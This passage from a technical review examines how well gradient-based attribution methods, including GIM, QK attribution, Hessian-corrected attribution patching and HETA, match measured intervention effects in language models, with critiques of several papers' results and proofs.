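To find self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues looked at the most influential one percent of attention weights and selected cases in which all positions with a weight above 0.01 had similar slopes $g$. They found 65 to 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately, and the temperature-adjusted gradient was closer to this joint effect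 than the ordinary gradient was. Since they selected cases that met the condition for self-repair, the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a model's total behaviour it affects.

They also used GIM to find circuits, which are small sets of connections responsible for a behaviour, in four models with 120 million to 8 billion parameters. For the main metric, they kept the highest-ranked connections, replaced the rest with values from another prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference remained across a range of circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking. A score above 1 can mean the circuit exaggerates the behaviour. On a second metric, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, GIM and integrated gradients scored about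 the same. Arora and colleagues later reported better circuits from learned rankings than from these hand-made changes to the gradient.

The input-token tests covered seven models and six text-classification and question-answering datasets. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction drops when the highest-ranked tokens are removed. For yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2-1B, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients, 0.26 for DeepLIFT, 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. GIM beat AttnLRP in most combinations of model and dataset, but often by a small margin.

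Edin and colleagues then removed each of GIM's changes in turn, using five models and all six datasets. The table shows comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over the 30 model-dataset pairs. Sufficiency is the drop in the prediction when only the highest-ranked tokens remain.

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
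| Without the temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature, GIM's new contribution, makes the least difference. Most of the improvement comes from the two changes GIM shares with earlier LRP methods. Halving may matter so much because double counting compounds with depth. If a signal passes through ten products and each one doubles its credit, the final score is about 1,000 times too large relative to a signal that bypasses them. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits, but they removed each change individually only in tests on input tokens.

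### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention layer becomes linear if we hold its attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. The slope then gives the exact effect of an input change of any size, provided the change doesn't actually alter those weights or divisors.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic use to trace a language model's computation, rely on this simplification. Their nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that often have a recognisable meaning, and their edges measure how much one feature influences another. The original method froze the attention weights and replaced each feedforward layer with a transcoder, a substitute built from sparsely active features. This made the interactions between features linear.

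*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that freezing attention can leave the most important step of a computation out of an attribution graph. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph computed with frozen attention has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another.

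Their extension, QK attribution, explains the attention score before the softmax. If the state at the attending position is a sum of pieces $u_i$ and the state at the other position is a sum of pieces $v_j$, the score is

$$\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)^\top W_{QK}\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. The pieces are features, a bias and whatever the features fail to capture. Each term gives the contribution of one pair, and the terms sum exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so that they know which scores to examine.

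For the second "Aunt", the important heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the aunt-and-uncle features on the "Sally" token, only where these heads compute their attention scores, made Haiku predict generic aunt names instead. The intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10 percent of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all other heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate by changing where they attend.

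In another example, Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Whether the question said "yellow" or "red", the later features received input from fairly generic noun features on the "banana" token, but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Freezing the attention weights would hide this comparison, because the comparison determines which heads attend to "banana".

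QK attribution explains the scores but not how they compete in the softmax. In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, it could account for all of the first score, yet lowering that score to 0 would change the output by only 0.003. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions but have no automatic way to find which of them affect the competition.

The extension also makes the graphs less linear than the original ones. Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer, instead of transcoders, to separate the contributions of individual heads. The original feedforward layers then lie between the features, so attributions through them again depend on the local slope for each prompt.

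## Second-order corrections with the Hessian

A second-order correction keeps the gradient at the current input and adds the curvature there, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. For an input $x$ and a change $d$, the estimate is

$$f(x+d)-f(x)\approx d\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at $x$. The extra term helps at a stationary point but does little on a plateau, where the curvature is also close to zero.

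### Curvature without the matrix

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of coordinates. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, that is about 17 trillion entries. But the estimate needs only the number $d^\top Hd$, and Barak Pearlmutter published a way to multiply a Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix in 1994. Current software does it like this:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient $g(x)=\nabla f(x)$, keeping a record of the calculation.
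2. Take the dot product $g(x)\cdot d$, treating $d$ as fixed.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to $x$, which gives the Hessian-vector product $Hd$.
4. Take the dot product of $Hd$ with $d$.

The third step works because the derivative of $\sum_j g_jd_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is $\sum_j H_{ij}d_j$. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$ with $d=(1,1)$, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$ and its dot product with $d$ is $x_1+x_2$. Differentiating this sum with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives $Hd=(1,1)$, so $\tfrac12d^\top Hd=1$.

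The procedure takes one forward and two backward passes. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

### What the curvature at one point can recover

The second-order estimate is a parabola along the line from $x$ to $x+d$ that matches the function's slope and curvature at $x$. The table shows this estimate for the earlier examples.

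| Function | Change | First-order | Second-order | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Two-token log-probability | margin 10 to −2 | −0.0005 | −0.0038 | −2.127 |
| Two-token log-probability | margin 10 to 22 | +0.0005 | −0.0027 | +0.00005 |

The estimate is useful only at the stationary point. The parabola peaks after the margin rises by one unit and then falls, so it wrongly predicts that a much larger rise makes the target less likely. An input that supports the target and one that opposes it would get similar corrected scores.

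The wrong sign reflects a general property of ReLU networks. Singla and colleagues proved that the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is positive semidefinite in these networks, so $d^\top Hd$ is never negative for the loss. Because the log-probability is the negative of the loss, the correction can never raise the predicted log-probability, whatever the input change.

Their result that the Hessian barely changes saliency maps for confident predictions also has a simple explanation. Let $g$ and $H$ now belong to the loss. Singla and colleagues look for the change $\Delta$ that raises the loss most, with a penalty on its size:

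$$\max_\Delta\; g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta-\lambda\|\Delta\|^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta=(2\lambda I-H)^{-1}g$$

When the model confidently predicts one class and the many other classes are equally likely, the Hessian $H$ is close to $c\,gg^\top$ for some number $c$, where $g$ is the gradient, so the solution differs from $g$ only in length.

The same relation limits what curvature can add to the estimate for a specific change $d$. If the first-order estimate is $u=g\cdot d$, the second-order estimate is $u+\tfrac{c}{2}u^2$. Two inputs with the same first-order estimate therefore get the same second-order estimate, even if removing them has different effects. With two tokens, the relation is exact at any confidence, and $c=p_y/(1-p_y)$, which is about 22,000 at a margin of 10.

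Singla and colleagues found a similar dependence on confidence in SE-ResNet-50, an image classifier that includes sigmoid units. They conjectured that second-order maps are more faithful at low confidence, but they didn't test this against measured effects.

### A reliability score and smaller steps

Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang apply the correction to attribution patching in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For a component whose activation changes by $\delta$, let $\Delta$ be the effect that activation patching measures and $\hat\Delta$ the first-order estimate. They split the error into two parts:

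$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi(\delta),\qquad |\Phi(\delta)|\le\frac{L_3\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

Here $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian can change between the two activations. If the remainder $\Phi$ is small, the quadratic term gives nearly the whole error. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

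A score far below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

In the two-token example, where the margin falls by 12, the score is 6. This correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the actual error is about 3,900 times the estimate. The slope and curvature shrink together on this plateau, so their ratio stays near 1 in size and the score is about half the change in margin, however flat the starting point is. In the earlier GELU example, where the input rises from −3 to 1, the score is about 5. This also flags the estimate as unreliable, although the correction moves the estimate further in the wrong direction.

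In an exactly flat region, the score's numerator and denominator are both zero. Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity whenever the first-order estimate is zero, so they flag such a component. The correction still leaves the estimate at zero.

Their remedy for large changes is to divide the change into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each one:

$$\hat\Delta_{K}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Big],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\delta$$

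where $M$ is the target score as a function of the activation, which starts at $a$. Each step has a remainder proportional to $1/K^3$ and there are $K$ of them, so the bound on the total error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

| Steps | Backward passes | Estimated change for a margin of 10 to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.427 |
| 4 | 8 | −1.832 |
| 6 | 12 | −2.031 |
| 12 | 24 | −2.106 |
| Actual change | | −2.127 |

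Twelve steps work because some of them start where the function is steep. Integrated gradients (IG) gets past a plateau the same way, and here it needs four backward passes instead of 24. The sum of four gradients at the midpoints of equal steps gave −2.108 earlier.

The midpoint version also has a smaller error bound. With $S$ midpoints, the bound is $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(24S^2)$. At the same number of backward passes, $S=2K$, and this bound is 16 times smaller than the one for the multi-step correction.

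### Results in fourteen settings

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The target score was the log-probability of the correct next token. There were three tasks:

- **Names:** The model names the person who receives an object, and the second prompt swaps the names.
- **Facts:** The model completes a factual statement after a random token has replaced one token in the prompt.
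- **Years:** The model completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year, again with one random replacement.

The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Integrated Hessians, a path method for interactions between inputs, gives the quadratic term half the weight needed for an error correction.

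| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG, 10 points | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 22.22 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 10.15 | 54.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 10.54 | 25.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 8.13 | 24.75 |
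| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | – | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 65.94 | 75.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 44.41 | 77.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 35.52 | 63.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | – | 71.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | – | 89.50 |
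| Pythia-410M, years | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 | 28.48 | 39.65 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 37.25 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | – | 21.17 |

One step lowers the error in thirteen of the fourteen settings, by 4 to 92 percent. The largest reduction, for Gemma-2-2B on years, deserves some caution because, according to a note in the published table, that task is incompatible with the model's tokenizer. In the remaining setting, Pythia-410M on names, one step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a change too large for a quadratic approximation, and five steps bring the error below that of attribution patching. With the same number of backward passes, five steps and IG are statistically tied in seven of nine comparisons, and five steps do better in the other two.

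GIM does worse than attribution patching in twelve of thirteen settings. It was designed for changes that affect several interacting attention scores at once, so testing one head at a time doesn't suit it.

On the factual prompts, most of the error remains after five steps, which is hard to attribute to curvature. IG moves one head at a time here, so with enough points it should reproduce the measured effect exactly. Yet on Pythia-410M with names, IG's error was 17.26 percent with 10 points and 18.47 percent with 35. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the reference differ in some other way. The paper also uses the 35-point result to argue that its five-step method beats IG with 3.5 times less computation, but IG with 10 points was more accurate than both the five-step method and IG with 35 points.

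More typical components have smaller errors, and the correction removes more of that error. This table gives the median relative error over all components tested, before and after a single step.

| Component | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1 → 1.1% | 5.1 → 1.3% |
| Neurons before the activation function | 35.2 → 11.7% | 32.8 → 12.1% |
| Neurons after the activation function | 4.3 → 4.0% | – |
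| Residual stream | 45.4 → 13.6% | 42.1 → 14.2% |

The paper's headline reduction of 72 to 90 percent for attention heads is a reduction in medians like these. It doesn't apply to the heads with the largest effects, which usually matter most to researchers.

Some of these tests may also involve changes too small to reach a softmax plateau. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, scoring by log-probability and scoring by probability gave the same relative errors to within 0.03 percent. The two scores would agree that closely only if the swaps changed the log-probability by roughly a thousandth or less.

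The corrections changed rankings only slightly overall. For GPT-2 on names, Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.568 before the one-step correction and 0.567 after it. But there were gains near the top of the ranking. For GPT-2 on years, the method recovered 83 percent of the true top five heads with five steps, up from 70 percent.

The GPT-2 head L4H11 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its measured effect was 0.765, and its first-order estimate was 0.174. The Hessian correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 was high enough to flag the head, but the actual error was 3.4 times the first-order estimate.

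### When the correction costs more than the measurement

Activation patching gives the exact effect of a single component in one forward pass. A separate Hessian-vector product for that component takes more computation and gives an approximation. IG with ten points per head takes even more. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, because each prompt needs 10,240 forward and backward passes. Activation patching on every head takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

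A Hessian correction therefore saves computation only if one product serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut. They put the changes of all components into one long vector $\delta$, compute $H\delta$ once, and read off the part that belongs to each component. But this gives component $i$ the correction

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component. Their own theory calls for $\tfrac12\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$, the curvature when component $i$ changes alone. For $x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$, the shortcut gives each input 0.5, although changing either one alone has no effect. Multiplying each component's change by a random sign and averaging over many draws would remove the interactions, at the price of more passes and some noise.

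The reliability score has a similar problem. Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high score. On GPT-2 with names, they report 97 percent of the full gain for 28 percent of the computation. But computing the score already requires $\delta^\top H\delta$, and the one-step correction is half of that number, so skipping the correction for unflagged components saves nothing. Using the score can save work only when choosing which components get further steps or a direct measurement.

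The score is a useful but imprecise warning of a bad estimate. Zhang and Wang tested how well it detected relative errors above 50 percent in 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, and its AUROC was 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of these bad estimates, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those flagged were bad. The AUROC rose above 0.97 when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects.

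### Local curvature and downstream curvature

The main theoretical claim in *When Attribution Patching Lies* is that errors come mostly from how later layers respond to a swap rather than from the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang compare the curvature of the final score with respect to a neuron's input $z$ with the activation function's curvature, $f''(z)$. The score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750 percent.

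This comparison leaves out a factor. If the neuron outputs $a=f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{da}+f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{da^2}$$

The activation function's contribution is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $dM/da$, the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. Without that slope, $f''(z)$ isn't in units of the target score, so it's unsurprising that $f''(z)$ alone correlates poorly and makes a bad correction.

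In the component table, the first-order error for neurons in Pythia-410M is 35.2 percent before the activation function and 4.3 percent after it. The samples weren't identical, but a gap this large suggests that most of the error comes from the activation function itself rather than from later layers. Taking the gradient at the neuron's output, as Kramár and colleagues do, leaves a smaller error (4.3 percent) than the Hessian correction does (11.7 percent). Attention-head outputs and the residual stream have no activation function at the point of the swap, so their errors come from later layers.

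### A few exact measurements instead

A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), drops the Hessian from its main method. It reports two patterns in attribution patching's errors. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign.

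Guided-AP exactly measures a small sample of components, drawn evenly from those with large, medium and small estimates. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimate of every component left unmeasured. On the feedforward neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent on three tasks, compared with using the same running time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

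Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured each attention head's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's average estimated effect on others. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent without any measurements on the new prompts. They project that, within a few thousand prompts, the method saves as much computation as the initial measurements required.

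On a single prompt, however, a component with a near-zero gradient still ranks too low to be checked. Unless it is in the sample, it gets only the same median shift as everything else, so an unusually large effect would go undetected.

### HETA: a gate, a curvature term and a masking term

Pramanik and colleagues use the Hessian differently. Their method, HETA, scores input tokens and doesn't estimate the effect of a particular change. The score of token $x_i$ for the target token $x_T$ is

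$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i\to x_T)=M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\,S_i+\gamma\,\mathcal I_i\big)$$

with $\beta=\gamma=0.5$ in the main experiments.

The gate $M_T[i]$ follows attention from the target position back to each token through all layers, weights it by the size of the value vectors, and scales the results to sum to 1. The masking term $\mathcal I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$. The curvature term uses the Hessian of the target's log-probability with respect to the embeddings:

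$$S_i\approx\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\big\|\Pi_iH\,\Pi_ir_k\big\|_1$$

Each $r_k$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s, $\Pi_i$ keeps only the coordinates of token $i$, and the norm is the sum of absolute values.

The masking term is a finite difference between two runs of the model, so it can detect an effect that both derivatives miss. In the two-token example, suppose the margin is a token's only coordinate and masking the token lowers the margin from 10 to −2. The masking term is then 2.126 and the curvature term is 0.000045. HETA would give this token a high score if the gate allowed it, but the Hessian would contribute about 0.002 percent of that score.

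The curvature term also misses interactions between tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues give capturing them as a main reason for using it. Because $\Pi_i$ appears on both sides of $H$, the formula includes only the second derivatives within a single token. For $x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$, with each input as a token, both scores are zero. The theoretical version of $S_i$ in the paper's appendix includes the derivatives across tokens and would give each input a score of 1, but the algorithm doesn't compute that version.

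The sum also mixes units. $S_i$ measures curvature per unit of embedding, regardless of how far the embedding would move, while $\mathcal I_i$ measures the effect of a specific change. Rescaling the embeddings therefore changes the relative weight of the two terms even if the model's predictions stay the same. The gate can also distort effects that the masking term measured correctly. If masking either of two tokens changes the prediction by the same amount, but their gate values are 0.9 and 0.1, their masking contributions differ by a factor of nine.

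### HETA's theory

Pramanik and colleagues offer a proof that gradient estimates must have substantial errors wherever there is curvature. Their Lemma A2.1 starts from the exact form of Taylor's theorem, which gives the error of a first-order estimate for a change $d$ as $\tfrac12|d^\top H(\xi)d|$ at some point $\xi$ between the original and changed inputs. They then claim that if every eigenvalue of $H(\xi)$ has absolute value at least $\mu$, the error is at least $\tfrac12\mu\|d\|^2$.

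The lemma's lower bound on the error is false when the Hessian has eigenvalues of different signs, because their contributions can cancel. For example, the Hessian of $x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so $\mu=1$. For a change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the lemma gives a minimum error of 0.5, but the first-order estimate and the actual change are both 0, so the error is 0. According to a remark after the proof, the error may be small in "sign-cancelling directions", which contradicts the lemma as stated.

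The theorem that HETA improves on gradients has a more serious flaw. It subtracts terms proportional to $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from an upper bound on the error of simpler methods, which assumes that adding any positive score reduces the error. The theorem doesn't limit these weights, so a large enough $\beta$ makes the bound negative, even though an absolute error can't be negative.

### HETA's results and how to read them

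Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for GPT-J, which has six billion. ReAGent, a competing method, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a smaller language model.

| Method | Soft-NC | Alignment (DSA) | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | −0.34 | 0.52 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
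| ReAGent | 1.68 | 3.60 | 0.57 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 4.80 | 0.60 |

HETA has its smallest advantage on the deletion test, the most familiar of these measures, which removes tokens in order of score. Another method, GiLOT, scored 0.59. On Soft-NC, HETA leads by a factor of five or more.

The reported alignment scores (DSA) can't have been computed as the paper describes. Each test input combines a story passage with a science passage that contains the answer to a question. DSA is the total attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the total on the story. Pramanik and colleagues scale the attributions to sum to 1 over the whole paragraph, so DSA can't exceed 1. But HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10 across the four models, and four competing methods also score above 2. The scores must have been scaled some other way, so it's unclear what their size means.

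Soft-NC and its counterpart Soft-NS have a known bias toward methods whose attribution scores are higher on average. Both metrics turn a token's score into a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with that probability, replaces the others with zeros, and rewards a method if the prediction stays close to the original. Soft-NC removes tokens with that probability and rewards a large change in the prediction. Higher scores therefore keep more tokens under Soft-NS and remove more under Soft-NC, so a method can do better on both without identifying the important tokens more accurately.

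The size of this bias is clear from a test with random scores by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They used movie reviews and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
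| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which keeps almost as many words as random scores do. Huang and Chan correct for the number of words kept by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent. With this correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS, averaged over five datasets, for both models they tested.

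Huang and Chan didn't evaluate HETA. How much the bias affects HETA's results depends on how Pramanik and colleagues converted its scores into probabilities. But HETA's lead on the uncorrected metric is weak evidence of better attribution, especially since its lead on deletion is narrow. The published values in the HETA comparison also use a different scale, ranging from −0.22 to 2.60, whereas Soft-NS lies between 0 and 1 under Huang and Chan's definition.

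The ablations suggest that curvature is the least important of the three parts. Averaged over four models, they gave these results on two tests, one of which swaps value vectors inside the model and one of which compares high-scoring tokens with annotated evidence:

| Version | Evidence found after a swap | Overlap with annotated evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Without curvature | 0.77 | 0.72 |
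| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Removing the curvature term still lowers both results, so the term may carry some useful information. Replacing the Hessian with the squared gradient also lowers the deletion score on GPT-J, from 0.61 to 0.52.

Other results in the same paper make these differences hard to rely on. One ablation removes the gate, and another gives every token an equal gate. An equal gate multiplies all scores for a prompt by the same number, so it can't change their order. Yet the two ablations differ on measures that depend only on order, with a rank correlation between active and passive versions of a sentence of 0.68 for one and 0.61 for the other.

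The running times are also implausible. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on GPT-J, using one A100 graphics processor. Masking each token in turn takes 512 forward passes per prompt, or about $3\times10^{18}$ operations in total. At its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, an A100 would need nearly three hours, or about half that if it reused its computations for the tokens before the masked one. Another table gives the same time for prompts twice as long.

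## How far gradient estimates are from measured effects in language models

Gradient estimates for language models can be nearly exact or unrelated to the effects measured by intervention, depending on the model, the task and the component. Estimates that get the sizes of effects wrong can still rank the important components highest.

### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching to a network's edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or feedforward layer to another. It averages each edge's absolute score over prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

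To check the size of the estimates, Syed and colleagues also patched the edges one at a time in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The gradient scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects ($R^2=0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they conclude that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

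The slope alone doesn't support that conclusion. In ordinary regression, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}=0.52$, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had almost the same spread. Errors that overstate some effects and understate others would give the same slope. The evidence of overstatement is better for a few outlying edges. As their activations were moved gradually from the clean to the corrupted value, the target score changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the gradient at the clean value predicted too large a change.

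Despite these errors, attribution patching recovered circuits well. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for three tasks, and on two of them it separated circuit edges from other edges better than the competing method, ACDC. ACDC tests edges with activation patching and removes those with little effect, which takes far more forward passes. ACDC did better on the third task with a target score that attribution patching can't use, the KL divergence from the model's original output. This divergence is zero on the clean run and never negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where every gradient is exactly zero and only the curvature could reveal an edge's effect.

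### How a poor estimate can give a good ranking

Suppose ten of a network's 100 edges each have an effect of 1 and the other 90 have none. Both sets of estimates in the table correctly assign zero to those 90.

| Estimates for the ten important edges | $R^2$ | Important edges identified |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.5, one at 6 | 0.27 | 10 of 10 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.89 | 9 of 10 |

The first set has the same $R^2$ as edge attribution patching, but it ranks every important edge above every unimportant one. Most of its squared error comes from one inflated estimate. The second set has a much higher $R^2$, but it misses an important edge completely, as can happen when the gradient is near zero. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a method has no false negatives.

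Ranking feedforward neurons by their gradient estimates works well for finding the few with the largest effects. In each layer of Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues directly measured the effects of the few hundred neurons, out of 14,336, with the largest estimates. These included nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

In the same experiments, the remaining error depended strongly on the task. For subject-verb agreement, measuring the 32 neurons per layer with the largest estimates brought the total error down to 1 percent of the total effect. Reaching the same level took 2,416 neurons per layer for naming the person who receives an object, and 5,664, or 40 percent of the layer, for factual prompts.

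### Differences between models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. Close agreement between the methods in one model therefore doesn't justify trusting the gradient estimates in another.

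It is also hard to predict where the errors will be large. Based on its theory of curvature, *When Attribution Patching Lies* predicted large errors for Pythia-410M on the names task, small ones for GPT-2 on the same task, and errors in between for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. But the measured errors for Pythia-410M and GPT-2 were similar, and those for Gemma-2-2B were by far the largest.

Attribution patching does badly in the residual stream, and removing normalisation, a plausible cause of the errors, made little difference in GPT-2 small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream before each layer in the original model, a normally fine-tuned copy, and a copy fine-tuned to work without normalisation layers. The estimates were about equally inaccurate in all three.

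This result suggests that relevance patching worked well on the residual stream more because of how it treats activation functions than because of its constant divisor. It also fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that plateaus in GPT-2 Large come from the feedforward layers. However, fine-tuning a model to work without normalisation may change how it computes its answers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of normalisation.

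### Gradients halfway between two states

The error also depends on where researchers compute the gradient. Let $g(t)$ be the target score when a hidden state has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its original value to its replacement. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start, $g'(0)$, so its leading error comes from the curvature. At the midpoint, the curvature terms from the two halves of the step cancel, and the leading error comes from the third derivative:

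$$g(1)-g(0)\approx g'(\tfrac12)+\tfrac1{24}g'''(\tfrac12)$$

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two estimates with the measured effects of swapping whole hidden states. They used the same combinations of sentence region and layer as in their frozen-attention experiment, and the target score was the log-odds between two answers. For the median combination in each model, the midpoint estimate was 1.01 to 1.03 times the measured effect. It was closer to the measured effect than the starting-point estimate was at 79 to 86 percent of combinations. In the middle layers, it was typically too large, by up to 5 to 10 percent.

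They could test the theory more precisely at the last hidden state before the output. Many of their test sets contained every prompt pair in both directions, so averaging the starting-point gradients uses the slopes at both ends of each path. This is the trapezoid rule, whose leading error is $g'''/12$. The midpoint's leading error is $-g'''/24$, half as large and with the opposite sign. In models that don't cap their logits, the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases.

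These comparisons favour gradients in two ways. They average over a task's test pairs, usually about 100, which lets errors on individual prompts cancel, and they use the log-odds between two answers, which avoids the flat end of the final softmax. When the target score is log-probability, an estimate from a single midpoint can still be far off. In the two-token example, it gave only a tenth of the actual change.

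Midpoint gradients also don't save compute over activation patching, because each state needs its own forward and backward pass. The gradient is more useful for studying many directions within the same state, because a single backward pass gives a first-order estimate for all of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz used it this way.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

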